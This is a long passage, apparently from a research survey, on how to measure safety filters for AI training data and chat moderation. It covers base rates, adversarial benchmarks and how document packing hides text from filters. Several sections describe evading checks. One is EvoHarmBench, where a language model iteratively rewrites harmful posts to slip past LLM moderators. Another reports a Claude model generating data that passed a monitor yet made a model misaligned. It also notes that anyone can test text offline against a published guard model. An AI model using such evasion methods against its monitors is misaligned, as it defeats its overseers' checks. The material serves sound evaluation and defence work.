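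AUPRC depends on the base rate because it is calculated from precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, notes that measures based on the ROC curve do not. That curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and neither depends on the share of harmful items. But the area under the curve can be high even when precision is very low. The filter in the threshold table would have an area of about 0.99, although its precision at the middle threshold is only 8.7%.

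Averages over several test sets also need checking, because the weighting can change which filter scores higher. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026), Llama Guard 3's F1 is 10 points higher than that of the nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma if five prompt benchmarks count equally, but about 1 point lower if each prompt counts equally. ToxicChat, on which Llama Guard 3 did poorly, supplies 41% of the prompts, while HarmBench, on which its F1 was 98.94, supplies under 4%.

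### Testing different errors separately

Some recent benchmarks use separate sets of items for different kinds of error. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModerationBench, which has four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post (kappa = 0.813), and a third settled disagreements. None of them was a professional moderator.

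| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from the whole network | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations, such as news media and government bodies | 0.0% |

Llama Guard's results on these sets show the base-rate problem in practice. Under its own policy, its precision was 0.93 on moderated posts and 0.09 on random ones. Its other results imply that its false positive rate was higher on the moderated posts, at about 20% compared with 11%. Precision was lower on the random posts because so few of them were unsafe. There were only 27 unsafe posts, so a single one changes recall on that set by almost four percentage points.

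The near-moderated set contains 346 unsafe posts that Bluesky's service had missed. A developer could look for misses in training data the same way, by labelling the passed documents that are most similar to those the filter removed. This should find errors much faster than reading documents at random. But it would not measure recall, because it would overlook harmful documents unlike any the filter had flagged.

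*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters for text, images, audio and video on 183,977 samples from 37 sources. It gives each filter three scores out of 100. Safety measures how well the filter detects harmful content, including items from adversarial test sets. Utility is its accuracy on ordinary harmless questions. Reliability is 100 × (1 − false positive rate) on harmless inputs meant to provoke false alarms. Some of these inputs contain phrases common in attacks. In others, the researchers removed all content by replacing the text with repeated placeholder words or the image with a blank one.

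One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, scored 80.3 for safety, 34.5 for utility and about 12 for reliability. It flagged every placeholder text, but its safety score is still high because many of the safety tests contain only harmful items and measure only recall.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gets 32.3, compared with about 42 under an ordinary average. But a filter can still score well overall despite a serious weakness. OmniGuard-7B has the best overall score of the specialised filters, at 86.0, but its safety score is only 67.1. For a developer mainly worried about harmful data getting through, another filter in the comparison, with a safety score of 87.2, may be the better choice.

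### Specialised subjects

General benchmarks may not show how a filter handles technical language. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so someone asking how to hide one may be asking for help with fraud. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,275 items on finance, medicine and law. A GPT-4 model wrote harmful prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia. Three language models from different companies then labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed on its category.

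Team members with banking experience audited the financial labels. They agreed very closely with the language models (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses), but they started from existing labels, which may have raised the agreement. No expert checked the medical or legal labels.

Some filters scored about as well on the specialised set as on general benchmarks, but others scored much lower. WildGuard's F1 on prompts averaged 84.2 across six public benchmarks and was 84.4 on the specialised set. F1 fell from 68.4 to 17.3 for ShieldGemma and from 36.7 to 0.5 for OpenAI's moderation model. Such low scores may partly reflect narrower policies, since a filter not designed to cover financial misconduct will miss most of it.

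The researchers' guard model, also named ExpGuard, had an F1 of 93.3 on the specialised prompts, 8.9 points above WildGuard. They trained it on items made by the same process as the test. When they left the specialised items out of its training data, its F1 fell to 85.3, so nearly all of its lead came from training on similar items. It may do less well on questions that real bankers, doctors and lawyers write.

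### From chat prompts to web pages and training rows

Most of these benchmarks contain short texts. The seven that Hu combined test a filter on prompts, exchanges, descriptions of actions and statements about groups of people, but not on web pages. A filter's error rates can differ considerably between short texts and web pages. The prompted filter that Mendu and colleagues built had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91 on OpenAI's set of short texts, compared with 0.87 and 0.79 on their web pages. The policies behind the two sets also differ, so length may not fully explain the gap.

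Some filters can't take a whole page at once. To test Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score. This gives long pages more chances to trigger a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless page of n pieces is:

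1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a page of 10,000 characters, or 20 pieces, that is about 18%. A filter that reads the whole page avoids this problem but may miss a short harmful passage. *LongGuard* (2026) found that WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero as the surrounding harmless text grew longer.

A filter may also flag the refusals that developers deliberately include in fine-tuning data, even when the samples are short. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. They asked guard models to judge only the response, so the verdict should have stayed the same. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses. A developer could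 not tell from a high F1 on prompts alone that Qwen3Guard or WildGuard could discard many refusals in this way.

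## What adversarial test sets contain and how to read their results

A filter can have a good average score and still fail on almost every item of one kind, such as responses that discuss a request while refusing it. Adversarial test sets concentrate on items like these, so a filter's error rate on such a set is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary data. The results can show what kinds of text the filter gets wrong, but only if the set also contains control items that resemble the difficult ones except in the one respect being tested.

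Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, an early set of this kind for hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and asked 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate what moderation systems get wrong. They then wrote 29 tests, 18 with hateful statements and 11 with harmless ones. Each harmless statement differs as little as possible from a hateful one. In one pair, the speaker loves immigrants in the harmless version and hates them in the hateful one.

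Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 statements. Röttger and colleagues dropped the 22 on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, and others made from the same templates, leaving 3,728. They had already excluded humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The labels are therefore unusually reliable, but the set can't be used to test how a filter handles disputed cases.

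### Harmless text that looks harmful

Röttger and colleagues tested two research models and two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of statements that each model classified correctly in three of the tests.

| Test | Research model 1 | Research model 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Harmless statements that negate a hateful one | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
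| Criticism that quotes a hateful statement | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective flagged nearly everything in these three tests, while SiftNinja flagged very little. As a result, Perspective looks excellent on the first row alone, as does SiftNinja on the second. These models are old, but the results still show why a test needs both kinds of statement.

Filters make similar errors on web pages. Mendu and colleagues found that most of their trained filter's false alarms were pages that reported a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. The filter's precision was 0.59 for hate and violence, compared with 0.88 for toxic pages overall. The prompted model that labelled the test pages also had trouble with news reports, so some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

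XSTest, a common test for chat prompts, is a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of them. That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would wrongly flag documents in a web corpus, where other kinds of harmless text cause false alarms.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of 975 documents that a classifier had predicted to be severely harmful. On re-annotation, only 2.7% were severe and 61% were harmless. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and domain registration lookups. The developers could tolerate these errors because they added written reflections to flagged documents instead of deleting them. A developer who deletes flagged documents would lose useful chemistry and code, and would not learn of the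 loss from XSTest. Some of the control items should therefore come from the corpus the developer plans to filter.

### Harmful text without the usual warning words

Other test items are harmful but contain few of the words that usually mark harmful text. In *HateCheck*, Perspective caught 98.6% of openly hateful statements but 85.0% of those that only implied hatred. One of the research models caught 90.7% of the open statements and 61.4% of the implied ones. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), well-known safety datasets overuse words with openly negative or sensitive connotations, so a good score may show only that a system reacts to those words.

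Test items that express harmful content in neutral language need two controls. The first is the same content in explicit language. If the filter misses that version too, the missing warning words don't explain the failure, and the filter's policy may not cover the subject. The second is harmless text on the same subject in equally neutral language. Without it, a filter that flags every mention of the subject would appear to have detected the harm.

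*Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, describes this pairing of harmful prompts with similar harmless ones as the established way to test for excessive refusals. Some datasets, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so the researchers had a language model write a harmless counterpart for each HarmBench request and then had people check the results. The check was important because the same model also served as attacker and judge in their experiments.

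### Harm in part of a sample, or only in a combination

Some samples mix harmful and harmless material. Each of these needs two controls: the sample without its harmful part, and the harmful part by itself. If a filter flags the isolated harmful part but passes the whole sample, the surrounding material caused the miss. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) applies the first control to requests that combine several media, such as text, images and audio. The researchers removed the harmful inputs and kept 550 of the remaining requests, all labelled safe.

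Samples can also be harmless alone but harmful together. The tester should also put each of these samples among unrelated ones, where the filter should pass it. The test also needs combinations that look suspicious in part but are harmless as a whole. *Multi2AV-Safety* reports that even the best of six guard models flagged 42.5% of 428 such image-text pairs. A check that compares many training samples could raise false alarms in the same way, since a large dataset contains many harmless combinations.

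### EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from 5,002 real posts on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had escaped a platform's moderation until users reported it, and a language model then selected it as a likely case of deliberate evasion. The posts are split roughly evenly among five categories: advertising that diverts customers elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Two professional moderators labelled each post independently, and a third checked the result.

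The researchers tested 13 language models as moderators, including seven large models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None was a training-data filter. Each model received a prompt with the rules for one category and decided whether to block or pass the post. In the first test, the models judged the original posts. In the second, another language model rewrote the posts over 12 rounds. It used one approach for each group of up to 25 similar posts, revised that approach based on the moderator's responses, and kept a revision only if it improved the group's score.

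A rewritten post could get past the moderator simply because it was no longer harmful. To exclude such cases, a language model compared each rewrite with the original and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the harmful meaning remained recognisable:

success = 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and the score is at least 0.5; otherwise 0

The success rate is the average over all posts. These are the results for the seven large models:

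| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success rate after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Every post in the set had already escaped one moderation system, so the 38.4% miss rate doesn't apply to posts in general. The rate also depends on the prompts. The advertising prompt told the model to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient, to avoid annoying ordinary users. A stricter prompt would probably have reduced the misses and increased the false alarms. But both tests used the same prompts, so, as Jian and colleagues point out, a lenient prompt can't by itself explain the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%.

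People also read 438 rewrites that moderators had passed. They agreed with the judging model on 228 of the 272 it had counted as harmful (84%), but they also found 128 of the other 166 harmful (77%). Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rate is a lower bound. This is doubtful, because rewrites with scores below 0.5 make up 38% of the check but at most 20% of the main results for the large models. If the percentages from the check hold for those results, the true rate is between about 67% (0.84 × 80.3) and 82% (which adds 0.77 × 19.7), still far above 38.4%.

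Fine-tuning three small models on ordinary moderation data barely helped. The data consisted of 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful. The attack success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points for one model and rose slightly for the other two. The rates for all six versions, three before fine-tuning and three after, were close to or above 90%, which left little room to see differences between them.

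EvoHarmBench has no harmless controls, so it can't measure a moderator's false positive rate. A moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Jian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody should use EvoHarmBench as a balanced test of moderation.

Outsiders may not be able to add the controls themselves, because it isn't clear what Jian and colleagues will release. In their abstract, they promise the full benchmark data, the evaluation framework and the code. In their ethics section, they say they will release only the framework, under controlled access, and withhold the raw samples and the platforms' metadata. Later in that section, however, they describe a released benchmark of anonymised texts with labels. Caution is reasonable because the texts could help people evade moderation, but without them, nobody else can check the labels or run the original posts through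 a training-data filter.

### Why training data needs a second label

Harmful training data does most of its damage through what the model learns from it. In a test of a training-data filter, an item that passes should therefore count as a miss only if training on it changes the model in the unwanted way. (Illegal material is an exception, because a developer must remove it whatever its effect.)

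Each item then needs two labels. The first records whether the text breaks the policy, and people can supply it. The second records whether training on the text has the unwanted effect, which testers can establish only by training a model.

The labels can disagree in either direction. A page of crude insults may break the policy but have no measurable effect on a model trained on it alongside millions of other pages, while harmless-looking text may have a large effect. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, explains in *Concept Influence* that common methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data often pick out examples that share words with the behaviour instead of those that cause it. A human annotator who judges only the text could make the same mistake.

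Whether an item is harmful to train on depends partly on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a harmful effect in another (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, 2026). A tester who reports that an item is harmless to train on should therefore say what else was in the training set.

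Training a separate model for every item would usually cost too much, and the effect of one item might be too small to detect, so labeling items in groups is more practical. Suppose a test set has 200 items that break the policy, and a filter passes 40 of them. By the first label, its recall is 80%. The tester then trains one model on a dataset that includes the 40 items, and a comparison model on the same dataset with harmless text in their place. If both models give harmful answers to 3% of test questions, the 40 items had no measurable effect in that dataset. If the first model gives harmful answers to 9%, the group as a whole counts as a miss, although some of its items may have contributed nothing.

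Testers need the comparison model because a model can produce harmful output without any harmful training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on datasets with known shares of unsafe images. Models trained on data with no images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe ones, at a rate of 23.1% when the training images were real rather than synthetic. A tester who saw that figure without a comparison might wrongly blame the filter. Unsafe output also increased in every case after fine-tuning on only safe data, so a tester should compare the tested model and the comparison model at the same stage of training.

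### Fixed sets and adaptive tests

A fixed test set gives every filter the same items, so results are easy to compare and repeat, but a good result applies only to the weaknesses those items cover. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which built hate-speech data over several rounds against successive models, says that passing *HateCheck*, one such test set, shows that a model lacks particular weaknesses, not that it recognises hate well in general.

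Developers can also train on items like those in the test, intentionally or not. In *Learning from the Worst*, annotators received suggestions for fooling the models, some of which targeted weaknesses similar to those *HateCheck* tests for. The researchers warn that *HateCheck* may therefore not be a truly independent test of their later models. One of the earlier models classified 91% of the hateful statements correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, and it did worse on the harmless ones than the model before it. If the researchers had tested only hateful statements, they would have seen an improvement but not the decline on harmless ones.

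An adaptive test measures how well a filter works against someone who keeps trying to evade it, and its ranking of filters can differ from that of a fixed test. On the original EvoHarmBench posts, GPT-5.5's miss rate was 4.5 percentage points lower than the next best model's. After 12 rounds of adaptive testing, the top three models were within 0.2 points of each other.

However, the result of an adaptive test depends on the tester as well as the filter. Jian and colleagues repeated the test of Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other language models as the tester. The success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with one and 12.3% with the other, which mostly refused the task or produced harmless rewrites. Reporting only the 12.3% would make Gemini look robust, even though it missed 37.1% of the original posts without any rewriting. Each replacement model also took over judging whether the harmful meaning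 remained, so stricter judging may explain part of the fall.

Testers can save the items from an adaptive test and reuse them as a fixed set. Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against one moderator and tested them unchanged on two others. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the original moderator. The saved items were harder than the original posts, but a developer who tested a filter only on them would still underestimate what an adaptive tester could do.

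*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive test of training data that Anthropic has automated. It reports that a Claude model eventually produced data that passed a monitor and made a small research model misaligned. The test was a "deliberately one-sided game" that let Claude practise against the monitor over many attempts. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models.

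### Attempts and access

If each attempt has a probability p of getting past a filter, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | If 1% of attempts succeed | If 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

A filter that stops 99% of attempts will almost certainly let through at least one in 500. To reduce the chance of that to 1%, the filter would have to fail only about once in 50,000 attempts.

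A filter that blocks every attempt in a test may still let some through later. If a tester makes 500 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, another 500 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Testers may do better over time if they learn from each verdict, but those who submit near-copies of a failed item may do no better after 500 attempts than after five. In EvoHarmBench, success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Its success rate is the share of posts that succeed under the final approach, whereas the table gives the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

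A single document that gets past a training-data filter will seldom change a model much, whereas a single harmful reply from a chat service may be all that someone wants. A test of a training-data filter should therefore report how many items passed, not only whether any did.

The number of attempts means little unless readers also know the tester's level of access. In EvoHarmBench, the tester saw each moderator's verdict and written reasons. Someone who posts text on the web hoping a developer will collect it normally sees neither. A customer who uploads a fine-tuning file may get one verdict on the whole file, sometimes with the kinds of harm found.

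A provider can limit how often a customer uploads files and can investigate repeated rejections. But if it filters its data with a published guard model, anyone can download the same model and test text against it as often as they like without the provider knowing.

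## How samples are cut into fragments, and what the filter then misses

A model seldom trains on documents in the form the filter checked. After filtering, the developer's software turns each document into tokens, joins it to others, cuts the result into fixed-length fragments and excludes some tokens from what the model learns to predict. A filter decision that was right for the whole document may be wrong for some of the fragments the model trains on.

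No published study seems to have measured how much these mismatches change a filter's error rate. They are inferred from how filters and training software work. Nobody knows how often they matter in real datasets, so examples of them have to use invented documents.

### From document to training sequence

Samples are tokenised before they are cut into fragments. The filter often has its own tokeniser, so 1,000 of its tokens may cover more or less text than 1,000 of the model's.

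The software then joins the documents into one long stream, with a special token at the end of each, and cuts the stream into sequences of equal length. This saves space, because giving each document its own sequence would require a lot of padding, which is filler that the model learns nothing from. But the cuts often fall in the middle of a document.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, proposed a more careful method called best-fit packing. It cuts only the documents that are longer than a sequence. It then takes the pieces in order of length, longest first, and puts each one into the sequence with the least free space that can still hold it. Their illustration has sequences of 8 tokens and five documents, of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. If the documents are called A to E, the two methods fill the sequences like this:

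| Sequence | Joining and cutting | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 8 tokens of A | First 8 tokens of A |
| 2 | Last 6 of A, first 2 of B | All of B |
| 3 | Last 5 of B, first 3 of C | Last 6 of A, all of D |
| 4 | Last 2 of C, all of D and E | All of C and E |

Joining and cutting, the simpler method, splits samples A, B and C. Best-fit packing splits only A, which is too long to fit in one sequence, and it needs no more sequences than joining and cutting.

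On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, joining and cutting produced about 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, and best-fit packing produced only 6,253 more. When Ding and colleagues trained models both ways, the models trained on best-fit sequences scored 4.7% higher on reading comprehension and 16.8% higher on tests of whether a model follows the context it is given. These results show that where text is cut affects what a model learns, though the tests don't measure safety.

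Developers still join documents together and cut the result into sequences. Reflection pretrained its Beam model this way on 23.8 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 16,000. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the plain version handles long documents badly, because pieces of one document can dominate several batches in a row and the cuts fall in the same places on every pass through the data (an epoch). Reflection therefore cuts long documents at boundaries that change randomly each epoch, then shuffles the pieces across the dataset before packing them. In smaller trial runs, this made training steadier and slightly more efficient. It also means that the model may be trained on the end of a long document well before the beginning.

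Two further settings control how the model uses a packed sequence. An attention mask limits which earlier tokens the model can use to predict the next one. Beam's mask allows only tokens from the same document, so unrelated documents in the sequence don't affect the prediction. A loss mask marks tokens that the model isn't trained to predict. Reflection masks the first token of each new document because no earlier token could help predict it.

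In simplified form, the training software computes this quantity for each sequence and adjusts the model to reduce it:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | cₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, cₜ is the earlier text that the attention mask lets the model use, and mₜ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other. With Beam's settings, cₜ never includes text from before the current fragment. A filter that evaluates whole samples may use text that is missing from cₜ, and it does not use mₜ.

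Beam's training also shows that the same document can be split at one stage and kept whole at another. In midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining, Reflection found that keeping samples whole was better, so it switched to a form of best-fit packing that drops any document longer than the sequence length. That length was 32,000 tokens at first and later 512,000.

### Text the filter never reads

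Suppose a document has 40,000 tokens, each training sequence holds 16,000, and the filter reads only the first 8,000 tokens of any document. For simplicity, the filter and the model use the same tokeniser, and the document starts at the beginning of a sequence.

| Fragment | Tokens of the document | Tokens the filter read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 16,001–32,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 32,001–40,000 | 0 |

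The filter has read only a fifth of the document and none of the last two fragments, but its output admits all three fragments to training. If the document contains one harmful passage of 1,000 tokens, equally likely to be anywhere, the filter has about an 18% chance of reading the whole passage. With 95% recall on passages it reads in full, it would catch about 17% of such passages. A test on short texts would measure the 95% recall but would not reveal this drop.

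Longer training sequences don't help with this. A sequence of 512,000 tokens would keep the document in one piece, but the filter would still have read only a fifth of it.

Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer, a filter for web pages, from a model designed for long text, but it reads at most 1,024 tokens. It scored higher than a version they trained to read 512 tokens, with recall of 0.81 rather than 0.79 and F1 of 0.85 rather than 0.83.

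The small gain suggests that the first few hundred tokens are usually enough to classify a web page. Many pages are also short. Ding and colleagues found that most documents in the data they packed had fewer than 2,048 tokens. These points offer little reassurance about books, long reports or forum threads. HarmFormer would read under 3% of the 40,000-token document.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The labels again came from a prompted GPT-4 model. TTP-Eval would be a stronger test, because specialists labelled its 491 web pages. The reported sizes are also inconsistent, since Mendu and colleagues selected 258,000 documents but their training, development and test sets total 281,000.

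A developer can close the gap by running the filter on several windows of each document. Five separate windows of 8,000 tokens would cover the example, but a harmful passage could be split between two of them. If the windows overlap by 1,000 tokens, any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one. The filter then reads six windows, or 45,000 tokens in total, about an eighth more than the document contains.

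A filter one hundredth the size of the model adds only about 0.3% to the computation even when it reads everything, so having it read only a fifth of the text would save very little. The saving is substantial for a much larger filter, and a developer might then have it read one window chosen at random from each document. This covers no more text than always reading the opening, but every part of a document has a chance of being checked, and the developer can estimate how much harmful text the later parts contain.

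### Short passages in long documents

A filter can also read a whole document and still miss a short harmful passage, as *LongGuard* found with WildGuard. A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose a filter gives each token a score and averages them, and a harmful passage of 500 tokens scores 0.9 per token while everything else scores 0.02. The average depends on how much text surrounds the passage:

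| Text the filter scores at once | Harmful share | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document (40,000 tokens) | 1.25% | 0.03 |
| One training sequence (16,000 tokens) | 3.1% | 0.05 |
| One passage (1,000 tokens) | 50% | 0.46 |

Any filter that gives one score to a long text has to weigh its parts against each other, though real filters don't take a plain average, and a good one may react strongly to a single sentence. The training loss, however, has a separate term for every token. If 500 tokens in a 40,000-token sample are harmful, the model is trained to predict them whatever the other 39,500 contain.

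If the filter detects the passage and removes the whole document, the developer loses 39,500 harmless tokens along with the 500 harmful ones.

Most test sets contain far less dilution than this. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and replies from language models, with a label for each word of the replies. A language model first labelled each sentence, and a rule then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. Nearly all the harmful replies came from harmful prompts, and in those replies 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words were harmful. The figure for words depends heavily on the labelling rule, which never counts a preposition as harmful. These replies average about 400 words, so good results on them don't show that a filter can find one bad paragraph in a long report.

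### Warnings in a different fragment

Some text is acceptable only because of what surrounds it. A history of propaganda may reprint a hateful leaflet after an introduction that explains what it is, and a filter that reads both should keep the document. If a cut separates them, the leaflet enters training without the introduction.

The risk depends on the distance between the two. If they are d tokens apart, the sequences hold L tokens and the position of the cuts is random:

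chance of separation = d / L, or 1 if d is greater than L

With 4,000 tokens between the introduction and the leaflet and sequences of 16,000, the chance that a cut separates them is 25%. In Beam's pretraining, the cuts move randomly between epochs. If they move independently, the chance that the model sees the leaflet without its introduction at least once in four epochs is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Fixed cuts would separate a quarter of such documents in every epoch and the rest in none. The average number of separated readings is the same, but random cuts separate more documents at least once. Someone who inspected the fragments from a single epoch would miss most of the documents that random cuts separate.

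Ding and colleagues give three examples of damage from badly placed cuts. In one, a program uses a variable whose definition is in another sequence. In another, a summary says that an earthquake happened on Monday morning, but the sentence with the day and time has been cut off. In the third, a conference's name and location fall on opposite sides of a cut, so the model cannot learn where the conference takes place. None of these is a safety failure, but cutting off a sample's introduction removes context in the same way.

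They also analyse a simple mathematical process. A sequence starts with a 0 or a 1 at random, and each later digit matches the opening one with probability p. A model trained on complete sequences learns p. If the opening digit is always in another training sequence, the model can learn only how often the later digits match each other:

p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.9, this is 0.82. When this model later receives a complete sequence, it therefore gives the second digit an 82% chance of matching the opening digit, although the true chance is 90%. It gives the opening digit too little weight even when that digit is present. The error shrinks as more digits follow, because together they reveal the opening digit.

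By analogy, a model that often trains on passages without their warnings might learn to give less weight to warnings in general. The analogy also suggests that a warning matters less if the passage itself repeats the point, as a well-written news report does by attributing each quotation. Real documents are far more complicated than strings of digits, so both ideas remain hypotheses for testers to check.

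A warning doesn't always make the text after it acceptable. Li and colleagues quote a reply that first explains that poaching is illegal and harmful, then, after the word "However", gives a guide for would-be poachers. A filter that gave too much weight to the opening would pass it. Cutting the reply after the opening would help a filter that judged fragments, because it would then judge the guide without the disclaimer.

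Developers can reduce separation by keeping documents whole. Best-fit packing removes it for documents that fit in a sequence, and longer sequences make more documents fit. Documents that are still too long can be cut at natural breaks. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason, splits documents at their headings first. If a section is still longer than 2,048 tokens, the software tries paragraph breaks, then sentence breaks, then commas and semicolons, and cuts at an arbitrary character only as a last resort. This keeps each paragraph together where possible, but an introduction several sections earlier will still be in a different fragment.

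Another option is to put enough context into the text that every sentence is safe by itself, as Maini and colleagues asked of their rewritten texts. The text can then be safely cut between any two sentences. Developers who tag unsafe text instead of removing it should have their software add the tags after cutting, because a tag that appears only at the top of a document will be missing from later fragments.

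### Tokens that are judged but not learned

Fine-tuning samples are usually short enough to stay whole, but loss masks can still make the text the filter checks differ from the text the model learns to predict. Many samples consist of a question and an answer, and developers often mask the question so that the model learns to write only answers. If a sample has 900 tokens of question and 100 of answer, the filter checks all 1,000 tokens, but the model learns to predict only the 100 in the answer.

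A filter can then flag a useful sample or miss a harmful one. If the question is harmful and the answer is a refusal, the filter may flag the sample because of the question, which the model would never learn to write. The developer then loses an example that would have made the model safer. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard both showed this tendency in Lek and colleagues' test. If a long, harmless question comes before a short, harmful answer, the filter may miss the answer, just as it may miss a harmful paragraph in a long document.

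Removing the question before filtering would cause new errors, because the masked tokens are still part of cₜ and the model learns to give this answer to this question. For example, "Yes, that's safe" is harmful if the question describes a dangerous combination of medicines, but a filter given only the answer could not detect the harm. The filter should read the whole sample and judge only the unmasked part. Testers should check that it can do this by pairing the same answer with different questions, as Lek and colleagues did.

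### How filters perform on incomplete text

Judging the pieces instead of the whole could fix most of these mismatches, but only if the filter works well on incomplete texts. A filter trained on complete texts may do badly on them, and FineHarm provides the clearest evidence of this. Li and colleagues wanted to stop a chat model partway through a harmful reply. They trained several language models to classify complete replies, then had them judge each reply after every new token. The system flagged a reply after a set number of harmful verdicts, between 1 and 10, chosen because it worked best on separate validation data.

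They also trained a model, the Streaming Content Monitor, specifically for incomplete replies. The table shows its results beside those of the ordinary classifiers. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall on harmless replies.

| Model | How it judged the replies | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Complete | 3.1% | 96.0% |
| ModernBERT | Token by token | 9.3% | 96.5% |
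| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Complete | 1.9% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Token by token | 20.8% | 98.7% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 1.5 billion | Token by token | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Complete | 6.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Token by token | 36.8% | 98.4% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | Token by token | 2.3% | 97.2% |

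The ordinary classifiers got worse on incomplete replies because they produced more false positives, though their recall rose a little. The larger Qwen2.5 model did worst, which may partly reflect poor training, since it also did worse than the smaller one on complete replies. But the smaller model's false positive rate rose elevenfold as well.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to training the classifiers on complete texts and then applying them to incomplete ones. Repeated classification is probably part of the cause too. The harmless replies average more than 200 words, so a classifier judges each reply more than 200 times on average, and at most ten wrong judgments are enough to flag it. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but a tester could do so by cutting each reply off at a random point and classifying it only once.

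The Streaming Content Monitor avoids most of the false alarms although it also gives a verdict after every token. It learns from labels on single words and from a label on the whole reply at once, and a further term in its training links the two:

penalty = −log(1 − h + h × t)

Here h is the model's score for the whole reply and t is the highest score it gives to any token. If the model scores the reply as harmful (h = 0.9) but gives every token a low score (t = 0.1), the penalty is 1.66. If t rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This trains the model to identify the specific tokens that make a reply harmful. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply to detect it.

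As the required number of harmful verdicts rose from 1 to 10, precision on harmful replies rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

These results only partly apply to training data. Each incomplete reply still had its beginning and came with the prompt that produced it. A fragment from the middle of a web page has neither, so it is probably harder to judge. The monitor was also trained and tested on replies from the same dataset, labeled in the same way. Still, the experiment gives developers good reason to measure a document filter's false positive rate on fragments before using it on them.

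### The cost of judging passages

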